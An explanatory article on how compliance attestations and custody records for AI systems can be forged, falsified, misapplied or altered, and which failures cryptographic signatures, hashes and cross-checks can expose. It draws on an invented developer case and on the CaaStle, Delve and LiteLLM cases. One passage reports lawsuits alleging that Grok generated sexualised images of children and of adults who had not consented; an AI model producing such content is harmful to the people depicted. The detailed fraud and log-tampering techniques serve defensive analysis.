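# Forged compliance attestations and altered custody records in AI governance, and the cryptographic defences against them

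## What compliance attestations and custody records are, and who relies on them

A compliance attestation is a statement by an identified party that an AI system, or the process that produced it, meets a requirement. A laboratory makes one when it reports that a model passed a safety test, and a company makes one when it declares that its hiring software follows the law. More broadly, an attestation can concern any artifact, system or process, and its purpose is to let other people rely on it. A custody record shows who held or controlled an artifact or a piece of evidence, for what period, and how it was transferred. The artifact can be a file of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who holds them can copy and run), a dataset, an evaluation report or a chip.

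AI governance needs both compliance attestations and custody records because officials usually rely on documents instead of inspecting a model. An attestation describes a specific item, such as a set of model weights, and a custody record connects that item to the one now in use. Even a careful test report is little help to a hospital if it is running different weights from the ones tested.

The signer is the party that makes an attestation and puts its name to it. The relying party is whoever then acts on the record, such as a regulator, a customer or another state. An auditor may examine the evidence behind a record and report to the relying party whether it supports the record. The auditor's report is itself an attestation, so the relying party also has to ask who the auditor is and who paid for the audit. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes AI audits as typically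 "ad hoc, vendor-commissioned, and non-binding". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on outside assessment of the leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives to them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, defines an "independent external" party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet that standard.

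### The Alder case

In this invented example, a developer called Alder trains a language model and stores the weights in four files. Alder gives the files to Birch, an outside evaluator. Birch spends two weeks testing whether the model's safeguards stop it from helping with cyberattacks, concludes that the model meets the required threshold, and signs a report. Alder sends the report to a regulator, which must decide whether to rely on it. Alder then copies the four files to a cloud host that will run the model for customers, and Alder and the host each record the date, the files, and the people who sent and received them.

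Birch's report is an attestation. Birch is the signer, the four weight files are the artifact, and the regulator is the relying party. The note of the transfer is a custody record. Alder also makes an attestation when it tells the regulator, perhaps only in a covering letter, that the model Birch tested is the one Alder will sell.

The regulator therefore needs to know whether Birch wrote this report and whether anyone has changed it since. It also needs to know whether Birch tested these four files or some others, whether the tests were any good, and whether the cloud host is running the same files today. Cryptography can help a great deal with some of these questions, but hardly at all with the quality of the tests.

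### Records that the law requires

Some of the records that matter to AI governance are ordinary trade documents. A company that exports advanced AI chips under an export licence has to state who is buying them, where they are going and who will end up using them. This paperwork is effectively a custody record, and the officials who read it do not track the shipment themselves. AI law requires other records, such as evaluation results and the logs of high-risk systems.

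The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, makes many such records compulsory. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. These are AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and national authorities that did not yet exist.

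From those dates the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must keep five kinds of document, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* lists. They are:

- the technical documentation;
- the documentation of the provider's quality management system;
- the documentation of any changes that a notified body (an organisation that a government designates to assess products) has approved;
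- the notified body's decisions and other documents;
- the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider itself states that the system meets the Act.

The system must also record events automatically throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the logs to show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and which people verified the result. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

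General-purpose models, the kind Alder makes, come under separate rules that already apply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model and what the evaluations found, and to give the authorities this documentation on request. That duty began on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The retention periods for these models come from the code of practice. Signing the code can help a company demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it, according to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025).

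| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five kinds of document for a high-risk system | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Article 18 |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Provider | 6 months | Article 19 |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Deployer | 6 months | Article 26 |
| Earlier versions of a general-purpose model's documentation | Companies that sign the code | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Transparency chapter |
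| Model evaluations and their results, for models with systemic risk | Companies that sign the code | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Safety and security chapter |
| Records of serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | Companies that sign the code | 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later | Safety and security chapter |

When a declaration of conformity is kept for ten years and the logs that would show how the system behaved are kept for six months, the declaration can remain on file for more than nine years after the logs are deleted. An investigator who arrives in the third year may find every statement about the system still on file and the raw evidence gone, even though nobody has broken the law.

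These rules also do little to protect a record from the company that keeps it. Articles 12 and 26 require logs, but neither requires any technical measure that would expose later editing. The transparency chapter goes a little further by requiring companies to keep their documentation as evidence of compliance and ensure that it is "protected from unintended alterations". But "unintended" covers a corrupted disk or a careless overwrite, not the deliberate alteration a regulator has most reason to fear.

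### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

The defences against deliberate alteration rest on a few cryptographic tools, and small numbers are enough to show how they work.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and with a good function nobody can in practice find a second file that shares it. A toy version numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiplies each number by the letter's position in the word, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. FAIL gives 6 + 2 + 27 + 48 = 83. PASS gives 16 + 2 + 57 + 76 = 151, so its digest is 51. Someone who recorded 83 yesterday and calculates 51 today knows that the word has changed.

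The toy has only a hundred possible digests, so a forger could soon find another word that gives 83. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, a number with 78 digits. A tiny change to the input produces a very different digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Developers can collect such digests with little effort. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a tool that a developer wraps around existing training code. While the code runs, the tool computes SHA-256 digests of the training data and the finished weights, records the software libraries and processor model in use, and matches each item to an article of the AI Act. It saves the results on the developer's own machine. These records help guard against accidental mix-ups, but they are weaker protection against a dishonest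 developer, who could change a file and then replace its digest too.

The Alder case has four weight files and so four digests. If Birch lists all four digests in its report, anyone who holds the files can recompute the digests and check that these are the files Birch tested. But anyone can compute a digest, and it doesn't identify who computed it, so Birch needs a key pair to show that the report is its own.

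A key pair is a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the owner gives to everyone. In RSA, one of the older systems, each key undoes what the other does. For example, Birch's public key might be the numbers 3 and 235. Anyone can apply it to a number by raising that number to the power 3, dividing by 235 and keeping the remainder. Applied to 10, this gives 1,000, which leaves a remainder of 60. Birch's private key is 31, and raising 60 to the power 31 and dividing by 235 leaves a remainder of 10 again. An outsider could work out this private key in minutes by factoring 235 into 5 × 47 and calculating the key from those factors. A modern RSA key uses a number of more than 600 digits, and its security depends on how hard that number is to factor.

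The owner of a private key creates a digital signature by applying the key to a digest. Suppose Birch's whole report is the word FAIL, with the digest 83. Birch raises 83 to the power 31, divides by 235 and attaches the remainder, 12, to the report as the signature. The regulator cubes 12 to get 1,728, divides by 235 and gets a remainder of 83, which matches the digest of the report it received. Now suppose Alder changes the word to PASS before sending the report on. The new report's digest is 51, but the regulator still gets 83 from the signature, so it can tell that the signature and report don't match. Alder cannot produce a signature that fits 51, because it does not have Birch's private key.

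Alder could still generate its own key pair and tell the regulator that the public key belongs to Birch. A certificate guards against this. It is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, signed by someone whose own public key the relying party already holds and trusts. For example, a national accreditation body might issue one that reads "the public key (3, 235) belongs to Birch until 31 December 2027". The regulator first checks the accreditation body's signature on the certificate, then uses the key inside it to check Birch's signature on the report.

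"Certificate" has another meaning in product regulation, where it is an attestation that a product meets a standard. Some proposals combine the two meanings. Saparning proposes that AI systems carry a signed certificate that works as a licence to operate, with an expiry date and a digest of all the evidence behind the decision.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) includes a sample attestation that shows how short a signed record can be. In the paper's scheme, an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may not put new software into service until separate authorities have vouched for it. One of these, the automated testing system, signs a few lines containing its name, the request the attestation applies to, an expiry time, and the test result, which is a pass with 94.2 percent of the code covered. The signature covers all of these details, so verification fails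 if anyone edits the percentage, extends the expiry time or attaches the attestation to another request.

None of this makes the 94.2 percent correct. If Birch tested carelessly, its signature on the report would still verify. As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, a valid signature shows that the authority signed the statement, but the statement may still be wrong. *Position* (2026), which proposes a standard format for AI risk records, also distinguishes integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, from truthfulness, which needs outside validation. It warns that without that validation, such records could decline into "compliance theater".

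### How evidence travels now, and who gains by falsifying it

Much of the evidence that regulators receive has none of these protections. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk on tamper-proof certificates for AI processes, Tina Morrison recalled that when she was a US federal health regulator, companies still submitted test reports as PDFs, and many pasted screenshots into them. Her agency relied on what she called "social trust" in the companies it regulated. Morrison now works for a firm that sells verification technology, so she has a reason to stress the problem, and she gave no figure for how common the practice is. But her description fits Saparning's account of conformity assessments under the AI Act, which he calls "document-based and episodic".

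A PDF can carry a digital signature, so the file format is not really the problem. A screenshot is worse because it is only a picture of some numbers, with nothing to tie them to a particular test, model or day. Anyone with an image editor can change a 61 to a 91, and the regulator cannot check the number by recomputing it.

The developer has the most obvious motive to falsify an attestation. A false pass avoids the extra training, repeat testing and months of lost sales that can follow a failed evaluation. An evaluator that softens its findings may keep a client. A chip dealer who names an innocent company as the final user can sell to a buyer barred by export rules, probably at a higher price.

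Companies can also have reason to falsify dates. Under the European Union's amended AI Act, a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market when the new duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption depends on the day the first unit of that type and model reached the market, so a company that missed the date by a month would have good reason to backdate a delivery note.

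A different set of people have reason to alter custody records. An intruder who has copied Alder's weights wants no trace of it in the access log. Alder may want the same thing, because a company that has signed the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. After an accident, a hospital that ignored a warning from its diagnostic software would benefit if the warning were missing from the log. The amended Act provides for fines when a company gives the EU's AI Office misleading information, but these don't deter a company that expects to go undetected.

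## How an attestation can falsely show compliance

When Birch's report arrives, the regulator checks the signature, finds that it verifies, and lists Alder's model as compliant. The step from "this attestation checks out" to "this system complies" depends on five premises:

1. The signature verifies.
2. The named signer controlled the private key at the time of signing.
3. The statement is true.
4. The statement concerns the artifact, configuration and date in question.
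5. A true statement of this kind means that the system met the rule.

The regulator needs all five. If one fails, Alder's model may still comply, but the report is no longer evidence that it does. Software can check a signature in well under a second, but checking whether Birch's statement is true may take as long as the original tests, so a busy official will be tempted to stop after the signature.

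### How each premise can fail

If Alder changes Birch's FAIL to PASS, anyone who verifies Birch's digital signature will detect the change, but an official who only looks for a scanned signature at the bottom of a PDF will miss it. The same official would accept a report that Alder wrote from scratch and marked with a pasted picture of Birch's signature. In both cases the regulator holds a forged attestation, meaning one that the named signer never made.

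A forged attestation can also pass the check. If an Alder employee copies Birch's private key from a poorly protected laptop and signs a PASS with it, the signature verifies, because verification shows only that someone used the key. The assumption that Birch controlled its key is false in this case. The regulator cannot detect the theft from the report and has to hear about it from Birch, which may not have noticed.

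A false attestation is one that the named signer did make but whose content is untrue. Birch might sign a report that the model refused 97 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks when it really refused 61 percent. Birch may have lied or miscounted, or Alder may have misled it. US prosecutors alleged this last kind of deception in December 2025, when they indicted a former senior manager at a cloud contractor. According to the law firm WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026), they accuse her of claiming that her employer had put required security controls in place and of hiding deficiencies from an audit. An auditor deceived in this way could sign a false report in good faith.

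Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits on 23 November 2026 against SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok, as Robinson reported in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (2026). The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. Virginia's single claim rests on misrepresentation and concealment. Signatures would not help settle such a case, because the states allege that the companies themselves made the false statements.

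Birch could also run no tests and sign a pass for a model that happens to be safe. The sentence "the model meets the threshold" would then be true, but the report would still be a false attestation, because an evaluation report also contains the claim that the evaluator ran certain tests and saw certain results.

A misapplied attestation accurately describes a system other than the one it is presented for. Alder might train its model for another month after Birch's tests and sell the new weights with the old report. Or Alder might sell the same weights that Birch tested behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but the cloud host has switched the filter off. In the second case, the digests of all four weight files match, but the report describes a different configuration.

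An out-of-date attestation was true of the right system when it was made. Birch tests the model in January, and by October users have found a way around its safeguards. The files' digests are the same because nobody has changed the files, but the January result is no longer a good guide to how the model will behave.

The last premise fails when a statement is true and concerns the right system but doesn't settle whether the system met the rule. The rule might require safeguards that withstand skilled attackers, while Birch tried only the questions an ordinary user would ask. Alder can cause this failure deliberately by selective disclosure, which means showing the regulator true attestations and withholding those that would change its conclusion. For example, Alder could hire four evaluators, receive three fails and one pass, and submit only the pass.

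A developer can make an unsafe model appear compliant by commissioning several evaluations and disclosing only a pass. Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one evaluation, and that the evaluations are independent. With four evaluations, the chance that it fails them all is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the developer has a 59 percent chance of getting at least one pass to show. With ten, that chance rises to 89 percent. A regulator that sees one report and doesn't know about the others will think the risk of a mistaken pass is 20 percent.

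### CaaStle: an altered audit, invented audits and withheld ones

CaaStle was a New York company that ran clothing-rental services for fashion brands. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025), the US markets regulator, sued CaaStle's co-founder and chief executive, Christine Hunsicker. The SEC alleges that she gave investors false financial statements from 2019 to 2025 while raising more than $250 million. The records were financial audits, but an AI developer could falsify an evaluator's report in the same way.

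According to the complaint, Hunsicker downloaded the auditor's signed report for the 2021 financial year and changed the numbers. She told investors that revenue that year was $120.5 million, when it was $18.6 million. She also removed the auditor's warning of substantial doubt about whether the company could stay in business. The audit firm left in 2023. For the 2022 and 2023 financial years, she allegedly wrote entire audit reports and forged the departed firm's signature on them. Her figures for 2023 showed a profit of $66.3 million, when the company had lost $81 million. A different firm had actually audited both years and attached the same warning about the company's survival.

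These are forged attestations, and a digital signature would have exposed all of them to any investor who had the audit firm's real public key and used it. The SEC alleges that before 2022 Hunsicker mostly sent investors income statements that she had made up and issued in her own name. Signatures would not have exposed these false attestations, because she could have signed every one with her own valid key. According to the complaint, she also received the real audit reports for 2018 and 2019 but sent them to no investor, which kept investors from comparing them with her figures. This differs from pure selective disclosure, in which everything disclosed is true, because the statements she did send were false.

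Investors began to uncover the scheme in late 2024, when several of them read the supposed 2023 audit report in Hunsicker's office and noticed errors and a missing page. One contacted the audit firm, which replied that it had not been CaaStle's auditor for years. Any investor could have made this enquiry earlier. It served as a signature check because the investor asked the named signer, through a channel the company didn't control, whether it had made the report.

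Even after a forgery is discovered, it can still deceive anyone who hasn't heard about the discovery. Hunsicker left the board in December 2024 but stayed on as chief executive, and the company told investors nothing until the following March. The SEC alleges that in those months she handed out more false statements and sold about $10 million of her own shares to existing investors.

### What a SOC 2 report is

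The second case concerns a kind of security report that AI companies show their business customers. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) engagement, a licensed accountant examines the controls that a supplier uses to protect its customers' data, such as limits on who can log in, and signs an opinion on them. Amy Pawlicki is a vice president of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body whose standards govern these engagements. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, she stressed that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, although companies often advertise it as one. The report can cover one to five areas (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and the supplier should have the work repeated every year. She said the level of assurance is comparable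 to that of a financial audit.

The report has up to five parts, and it matters who writes each:

- the auditor's overall opinion, which only the auditor may write;
- a signed assertion by the company's management that its account is accurate;
- the company's description of its own systems and security;
- a list of controls, which the company supplies, with the tests and results for each, which must come from the auditor;
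- any further information that the company wants to add.

In a Type II report the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, often several months.

### Delve: how the analysis worked

Delve, an American company founded in 2023, sells software that helps other companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver, an anonymous former customer, alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed without checking. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* dates the article to 18 March 2026.

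The evidence came from a leak. In December 2025, several hundred customers received an email saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver and people at other customer companies obtained the files and converted them to text. Of the 575 files, 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard.

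DeepDelver then searched the 494 reports for particular sentences. One about software that scans employees' devices appeared in 493, although it comes from the part in which a company describes its own security, where reports ought to differ most. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492, and a nearly meaningless one about cloud infrastructure in 493. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that 493 of the 494 reports were "nearly identical", but a search for a few sentences cannot establish that.

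The 259 Type II reports give better evidence, because the repeated text includes the auditors' results. According to every report, the auditor could not test the control on security incidents because the client had had none, and the client had neither lost a customer nor made significant changes to its key staff. Even if each company had a 90 percent chance of keeping all its customers through a three-month review period, which is generous, the chance that all 259 did so independently would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. In every report, the result beside the control on cybersecurity insurance also described whether any incidents had occurred, not whether the client was insured.

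Even more damaging, some of the drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the client had supplied its signature, company description or network diagram. Someone had typed "sdf" into the spreadsheet as a trial, and a report existed for a company called "sdf", with an auditor's opinion. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the conclusion.

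All of this concerns drafts, and an auditor could in principle test everything afterwards and correct the text. DeepDelver therefore compared draft and final reports for two customers, Ziina and Cluely, and found the wording unchanged. The only difference in Ziina's case was the audit firm's digital signature. Two final reports are a small sample from several hundred. DeepDelver is also anonymous, was an unhappy customer, and admits that their employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate. However, DeepDelver put the leaked reports online, so anyone can repeat the searches. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* describes further evidence from DeepDelver, who checked 322 public web pages on which Delve's customers listed their security measures and found the same set of controls on 321 of them.

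### Which premise failed at Delve

If the allegations are right, the Delve reports are false attestations rather than forged ones, because the audit firms did sign them. A customer that checked the digital signature on Ziina's report would have found it valid, but that would not have shown whether anyone had tested Ziina's controls.

The allegations would not show that the companies' security was bad. Scape, a Delve customer, made this point in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026). It wrote that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve, and that the open question is whether Delve properly verified them. That may well be true, but a buyer who accepts it is relying on Scape's word, and companies pay for outside audits so that their customers don't have to do that.

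The only leaked report that did not follow the template was for Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, which had written a detailed description of its own systems. According to DeepDelver, the company also claimed in that description that the examination covered all five areas, although the report contained tests only for security. A buyer who took the report as evidence about privacy would be relying on tests that didn't address it.

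False statements also spread from one document to the next. DeepDelver's employer adopted Delve's ready-made policies, which described measures the company did not have. When a prospective buyer sent a security questionnaire, Delve's software used those policies to fill in about 70 percent of it. The answers included a claim that the company had commissioned a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts), but no such test had taken place. The employer left the answers unchanged.

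### What Delve denied and offered

Delve denies the allegations. After the leak in December, its chief executive told customers that the email contained false claims and that their audit reports remained valid. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, published after the March article, Delve says that it collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence, and provides the customer with a draft report to edit. It says that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. In a later statement, Delve said that the anonymous posts used fabricated claims and "cherry-picked screenshots", and that policy templates are standard on every compliance platform. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* reports that the founders called the affair a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on 3 April.

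Templates are ordinary for company policies and for the standard wording of an audit opinion. But by Delve's own account, customers edit a draft before the auditors test anything, so the draft should contain no test results. The leaked drafts contained test results.

Delve stood by its work but also announced changes and new support measures for its customers. According to DeepDelver, the company had earlier paired customers who threatened to leave with an outside security consultant, but the customers still had to do all the work by hand. The start-up programme Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and some customers moved elsewhere. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

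### What the authorities have done

No government agency appears to have announced action against Delve. The response has come from the accounting profession, which had seen the problem before DeepDelver wrote about it. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* warned that large numbers of poor SOC 2 reports could erode confidence in the service, and advised reporting substandard firms to the state boards that license accountants. In April, AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) explained how business deals with makers of SOC 2 software can threaten an auditor's independence.

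The more practical change concerns peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work. In May, the AICPA told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Where reviewers see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timetables, they may now select about five reports and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor its work to each client, the reviewer should classify the engagements as "nonconforming". From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early in the process.

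Comparing different clients' reports is the right way to detect this kind of falsification. A templated report can look sensible on its own, and the buyer usually has no other client's report to compare it with. A peer reviewer with five of these reports would notice within an hour that, according to all of them, the client had lost no customers.

But a new accounting firm's first peer review normally falls due 18 months after it enrols, as Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. Until then the firm can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled, and buyers may take this to mean that somebody has checked its work. The people behind a discredited firm could also set up a new one and start the 18 months again. Pearlman works for a company that sells supplier checks, so he has an interest in pointing out this weakness, but it follows from the timing rule itself.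 The AICPA has power over its members but not over software companies, and Pearlman describes a notice in which it promises action against members if the auditors in an unnamed vendor's case turn out to have been unlicensed, outside peer review or below professional standards.

### LiteLLM: would a sound report have helped?

LiteLLM makes a gateway, software that lets a program reach many different AI models. Millions of developers use it, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. The company had obtained its security certifications through Delve. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reports that malware infected LiteLLM's open-source project in 2026. LiteLLM then dropped Delve. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would redo its SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification with Vanta,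 another compliance company, and find independent auditors to verify the results.

The LiteLLM infection does not prove what happens when a certificate is hollow, because it could also have followed an honest audit. Suppose LiteLLM had hired a scrupulous auditor who wrote an entirely accurate report. The report would have covered the controls that LiteLLM chose to list. If none of them governed who could publish a new version of the open-source package, the auditor would have had no such control to test and no failure to record. The description of the system might have left out the package, since customers' data sits in the company's hosted service and the package is a file that anyone can download. The tests would also have covered past months, and a control that worked throughout that period can fail a week later.

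A serious audit might still have helped. An experienced auditor could have asked about the missing control, and staff who have to produce real evidence tend to find gaps as they look for it. But an audit doesn't guarantee these side effects. A SOC 2 report gives "reasonable assurance" that the listed controls were in place and working, and a buyer who takes it to mean that attackers cannot get malware into the product is assuming something no auditor promised. LiteLLM's customers will learn from recertification whether the new report is true, but malware risks outside the report's scope will remain unassessed.

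AI rules have the same gap. Saparning observes that a company can follow an ISO standard in full and still deploy a system that is biased, unsafe or uncontrollable, because such certification shows only that the company followed the right procedures.

### Do hashes and signed audits expose fake ones?

Saparning's own remedy is the AI Deployment Authorisation Score, the signed licence to operate mentioned earlier. Each piece of evidence would be given a digest and a timestamp, then the whole bundle would be hashed and the result signed. Saparning counts forged audits and fake logs among the gravest risks in AI governance, and says his scheme deals with them. He writes that fake audits are undetectable in traditional governance, but that under his scheme "hash mismatch exposes fraud".

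Comparing a document's digest with that of the genuine version can expose an altered copy. This would have exposed CaaStle's altered 2021 audit if the auditor had published the genuine report's digest. An invented audit has no genuine version to compare against, so it needs a different check. CaaStle's invented reports would have failed a signature check, because Hunsicker did not have the audit firm's key. A report that a real audit firm signs without doing any work passes both checks. If Delve's auditors had used Saparning's scheme, every digest would have matched, every signature would have verified, and the public log would have preserved the reports exactly as the auditors signed them.

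The scheme also checks that all the required kinds of evidence are present, correctly hashed and consistent with each other. Saparning relies on this check to prevent selective disclosure and "paper compliance". It would catch a developer that left out a compulsory document, but not one that submitted ready-made board minutes of the kind DeepDelver describes, because those minutes are present, hash correctly and are consistent with the other evidence. It also would not reveal the three evaluators who failed Alder's model, unless the rules required Alder to register each evaluation before it began.

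| Failure | Do digests and signed audits expose it? |
|---|---|
| Alder edits Birch's report after Birch signs it | Yes, if the regulator checks the signature |
| Alder invents a report in Birch's name | Yes, if the regulator has Birch's real public key |
| A thief signs with Birch's key | No, until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key |
| Birch signs something untrue | No |
| Alder uses the report for different weights | Yes, if the report lists the digests and someone compares them with the files in use |
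| The host switches off the filter | Only if the report records the configuration and someone inspects the running system |
| The report is out of date | Partly: an expiry date sets a limit, but the digests still match |
| Alder withholds unfavourable reports | Only those that the rules list as compulsory |

To catch a false statement, someone must repeat the test, inspect the raw evidence or obtain proof that the computation took place. If the evidence proves inaccurate, Saparning lets an authority revoke the certificate, and everyone who consults the log will see the revocation. This would have helped at CaaStle, where investors kept buying shares for three months after the board knew.

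The scheme also makes the certificate itself the legal permission to operate. This is meant to secure the last premise, that a true statement means the system met the rule. A system receives five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability, and passes only if every score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 70, a system with scores of 90, 85, 88, 40 and 92 is refused, because its other scores cannot make up for the 40 for human control.

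The result then depends on whether the scores measure the right things, and the paper defines the risk score inconsistently. Saparning defines it as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system gets a higher score, and the rule approves high scores. Elsewhere he treats a falling risk score as grounds for suspension, so he evidently means 100 to be the safest score. A programmer who followed the definition as written would build a system that licenses dangerous AI and refuses safe AI, and the signature on every licence would still verify.

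## How altered custody records can claim control or hide tampering

Birch's report is evidence about four weight files on the days Birch tested them. Custody records should show where the files have been since then and who could have changed them, but anyone who can edit the records can falsify that history.

### Possession, control, ownership and authorship

The "holder" in a custody record can mean the party with possession, control, ownership or authorship of the artifact. Possession is having the artifact, such as a copy of the files on one's own disks or a chip in one's own building. Control is the power to decide what happens to it, including who may run, copy, change or delete it. Ownership is the legal right to it, and authorship is having made it.

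After Alder copies its weights to the cloud host, both companies possess them. Alder is the owner and author. Control is split, because Alder decides which customers may use the model, while the host's administrators can copy the files or switch off the filter even if the contract forbids it. If Alder encrypted the files and kept the key to itself, the host would still possess them but would have very little control and could not run the model.

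A record can therefore be right about one of these and wrong about another. Suppose the host's account page lists Alder as the holder of the files, but one of the host's administrators has taken a copy home. The page is correct about ownership but doesn't reliably show who possesses the files, because the administrator now possesses and controls that copy. Alder's own papers, which name Alder as owner and author, remain accurate. If Alder had started from another company's published weights and trained them further, a record naming Alder as the sole author would be false, even though Alder possessed and controlled the files.

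Files are harder to track than objects because a transfer leaves the sender's copy in place. A chip can only be in one place at a time, so good evidence that it is in one country rules out its being in any other. But a note that Birch "returned" the weights to Alder shows only that Alder has them, which was true all along, and Birch may still have a copy. No custody record can prove that nobody else holds one.

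### Six ways to alter a record

Suppose that a complete and honest record of Alder's weights has six entries:

1. 3 March: Alder stores the finished weights.
2. 5 March: Birch receives a copy.
3. 19 March: Birch finishes its tests.
4. 21 March: Alder trains the model for another day and stores the new weights.
5. 24 March: The cloud host receives a copy of the new weights.
6. 2 April: An administrator at the host copies the files to a portable drive.

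| Alteration | Example | What it lets a party claim or deny |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Birch adds "20 March: Birch deletes its copy", although it kept the copy | Birch can claim that a later leak must have come from someone else |
| Deletion | Alder removes the extra training on 21 March | Alder can deny that the model has changed since the tests |
| Back-dating | Alder approves the host's security in April and dates the approval 23 March | Alder can claim that it checked the host before handing over the files |
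| Reordering | Alder moves the extra training ahead of Birch's tests | Alder can claim that Birch tested the final version |
| Changed holder | The host replaces its administrator's name with that of an Alder engineer | The host can deny that its own staff took the files |
| Cut-off ending | The host hands over a log that stops on 1 April | The host can deny that anything happened afterwards |

Comparing records kept by different parties can expose some of these changes. Alder and the host both noted the transfer on 24 March, so if one of them changes the date, their notes will no longer match. If Birch's report and the transfer note both list digests, comparing them will show that the host received different files from the ones Birch tested, even if Alder has altered the entries in between. But only the host recorded what its administrator did on 2 April, so there is no other record to check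 that entry against.

Removing entries from the end of a custody log is especially hard to detect because every remaining entry is true. If each entry is linked to the one before it, removing entries from the middle breaks a link, but removing the last ones leaves the remaining links intact. An investigator would need evidence from another source that the log was once longer.

### Evidence that passes through the suspect's hands

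Someone who wants to alter a record usually needs access to it after it is made and before anyone else relies on it. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024), a study from the US research organisation MITRE, identifies who has that chance in remote attestation, where a computer measures its own software and sends the results to an appraiser elsewhere. A measurement might be the digest of the files that start the operating system. An attacker may control some of the programs that take the measurements and pass them on.

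The study divides the computer into "places", each with its own signing function that all components in that place, and no others, can use. The two places that matter in the examples are userspace, where ordinary programs run, and kernelspace, where the core of the operating system runs and ordinary programs have no access.

In each example, an attacker has already corrupted a virus checker in userspace. A trusted program in kernelspace measures the virus checker and correctly detects a problem. The designs differ in how this finding reaches the appraiser.

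In the simplest design, the kernel program gives its finding to the virus checker, which adds its own report on the rest of the system and sends both to the appraiser. The corrupted virus checker changes the kernel program's bad result to a good one, so the appraiser finds nothing wrong. The study calls this a conflict of interest because the suspected component alone holds the evidence against it. Alder is in the same position when it delivers Birch's report to the regulator.

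The attacker's job is harder if the kernel program also sends its finding to an inventory program, which lists what is installed on the device. If the attacker alters only the virus checker's copy, the appraiser receives one good result and one bad one. To stay hidden, the attacker must also corrupt the inventory program or something that handles its output later. According to the study, this may not be difficult, because the inventory program, like the virus checker, is an ordinary userspace program.

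In the strongest design, the kernel program signs its finding in kernelspace before passing it to the virus checker, which cannot use the kernelspace key. If the virus checker edits the finding, the signature no longer verifies. If it omits the finding, the appraiser will notice, because the appraiser knows in advance which results to expect. In practice, the appraiser should also send a new random number for the kernel program to sign along with the finding. Otherwise the virus checker could submit an old clean result, whose signature would still verify.

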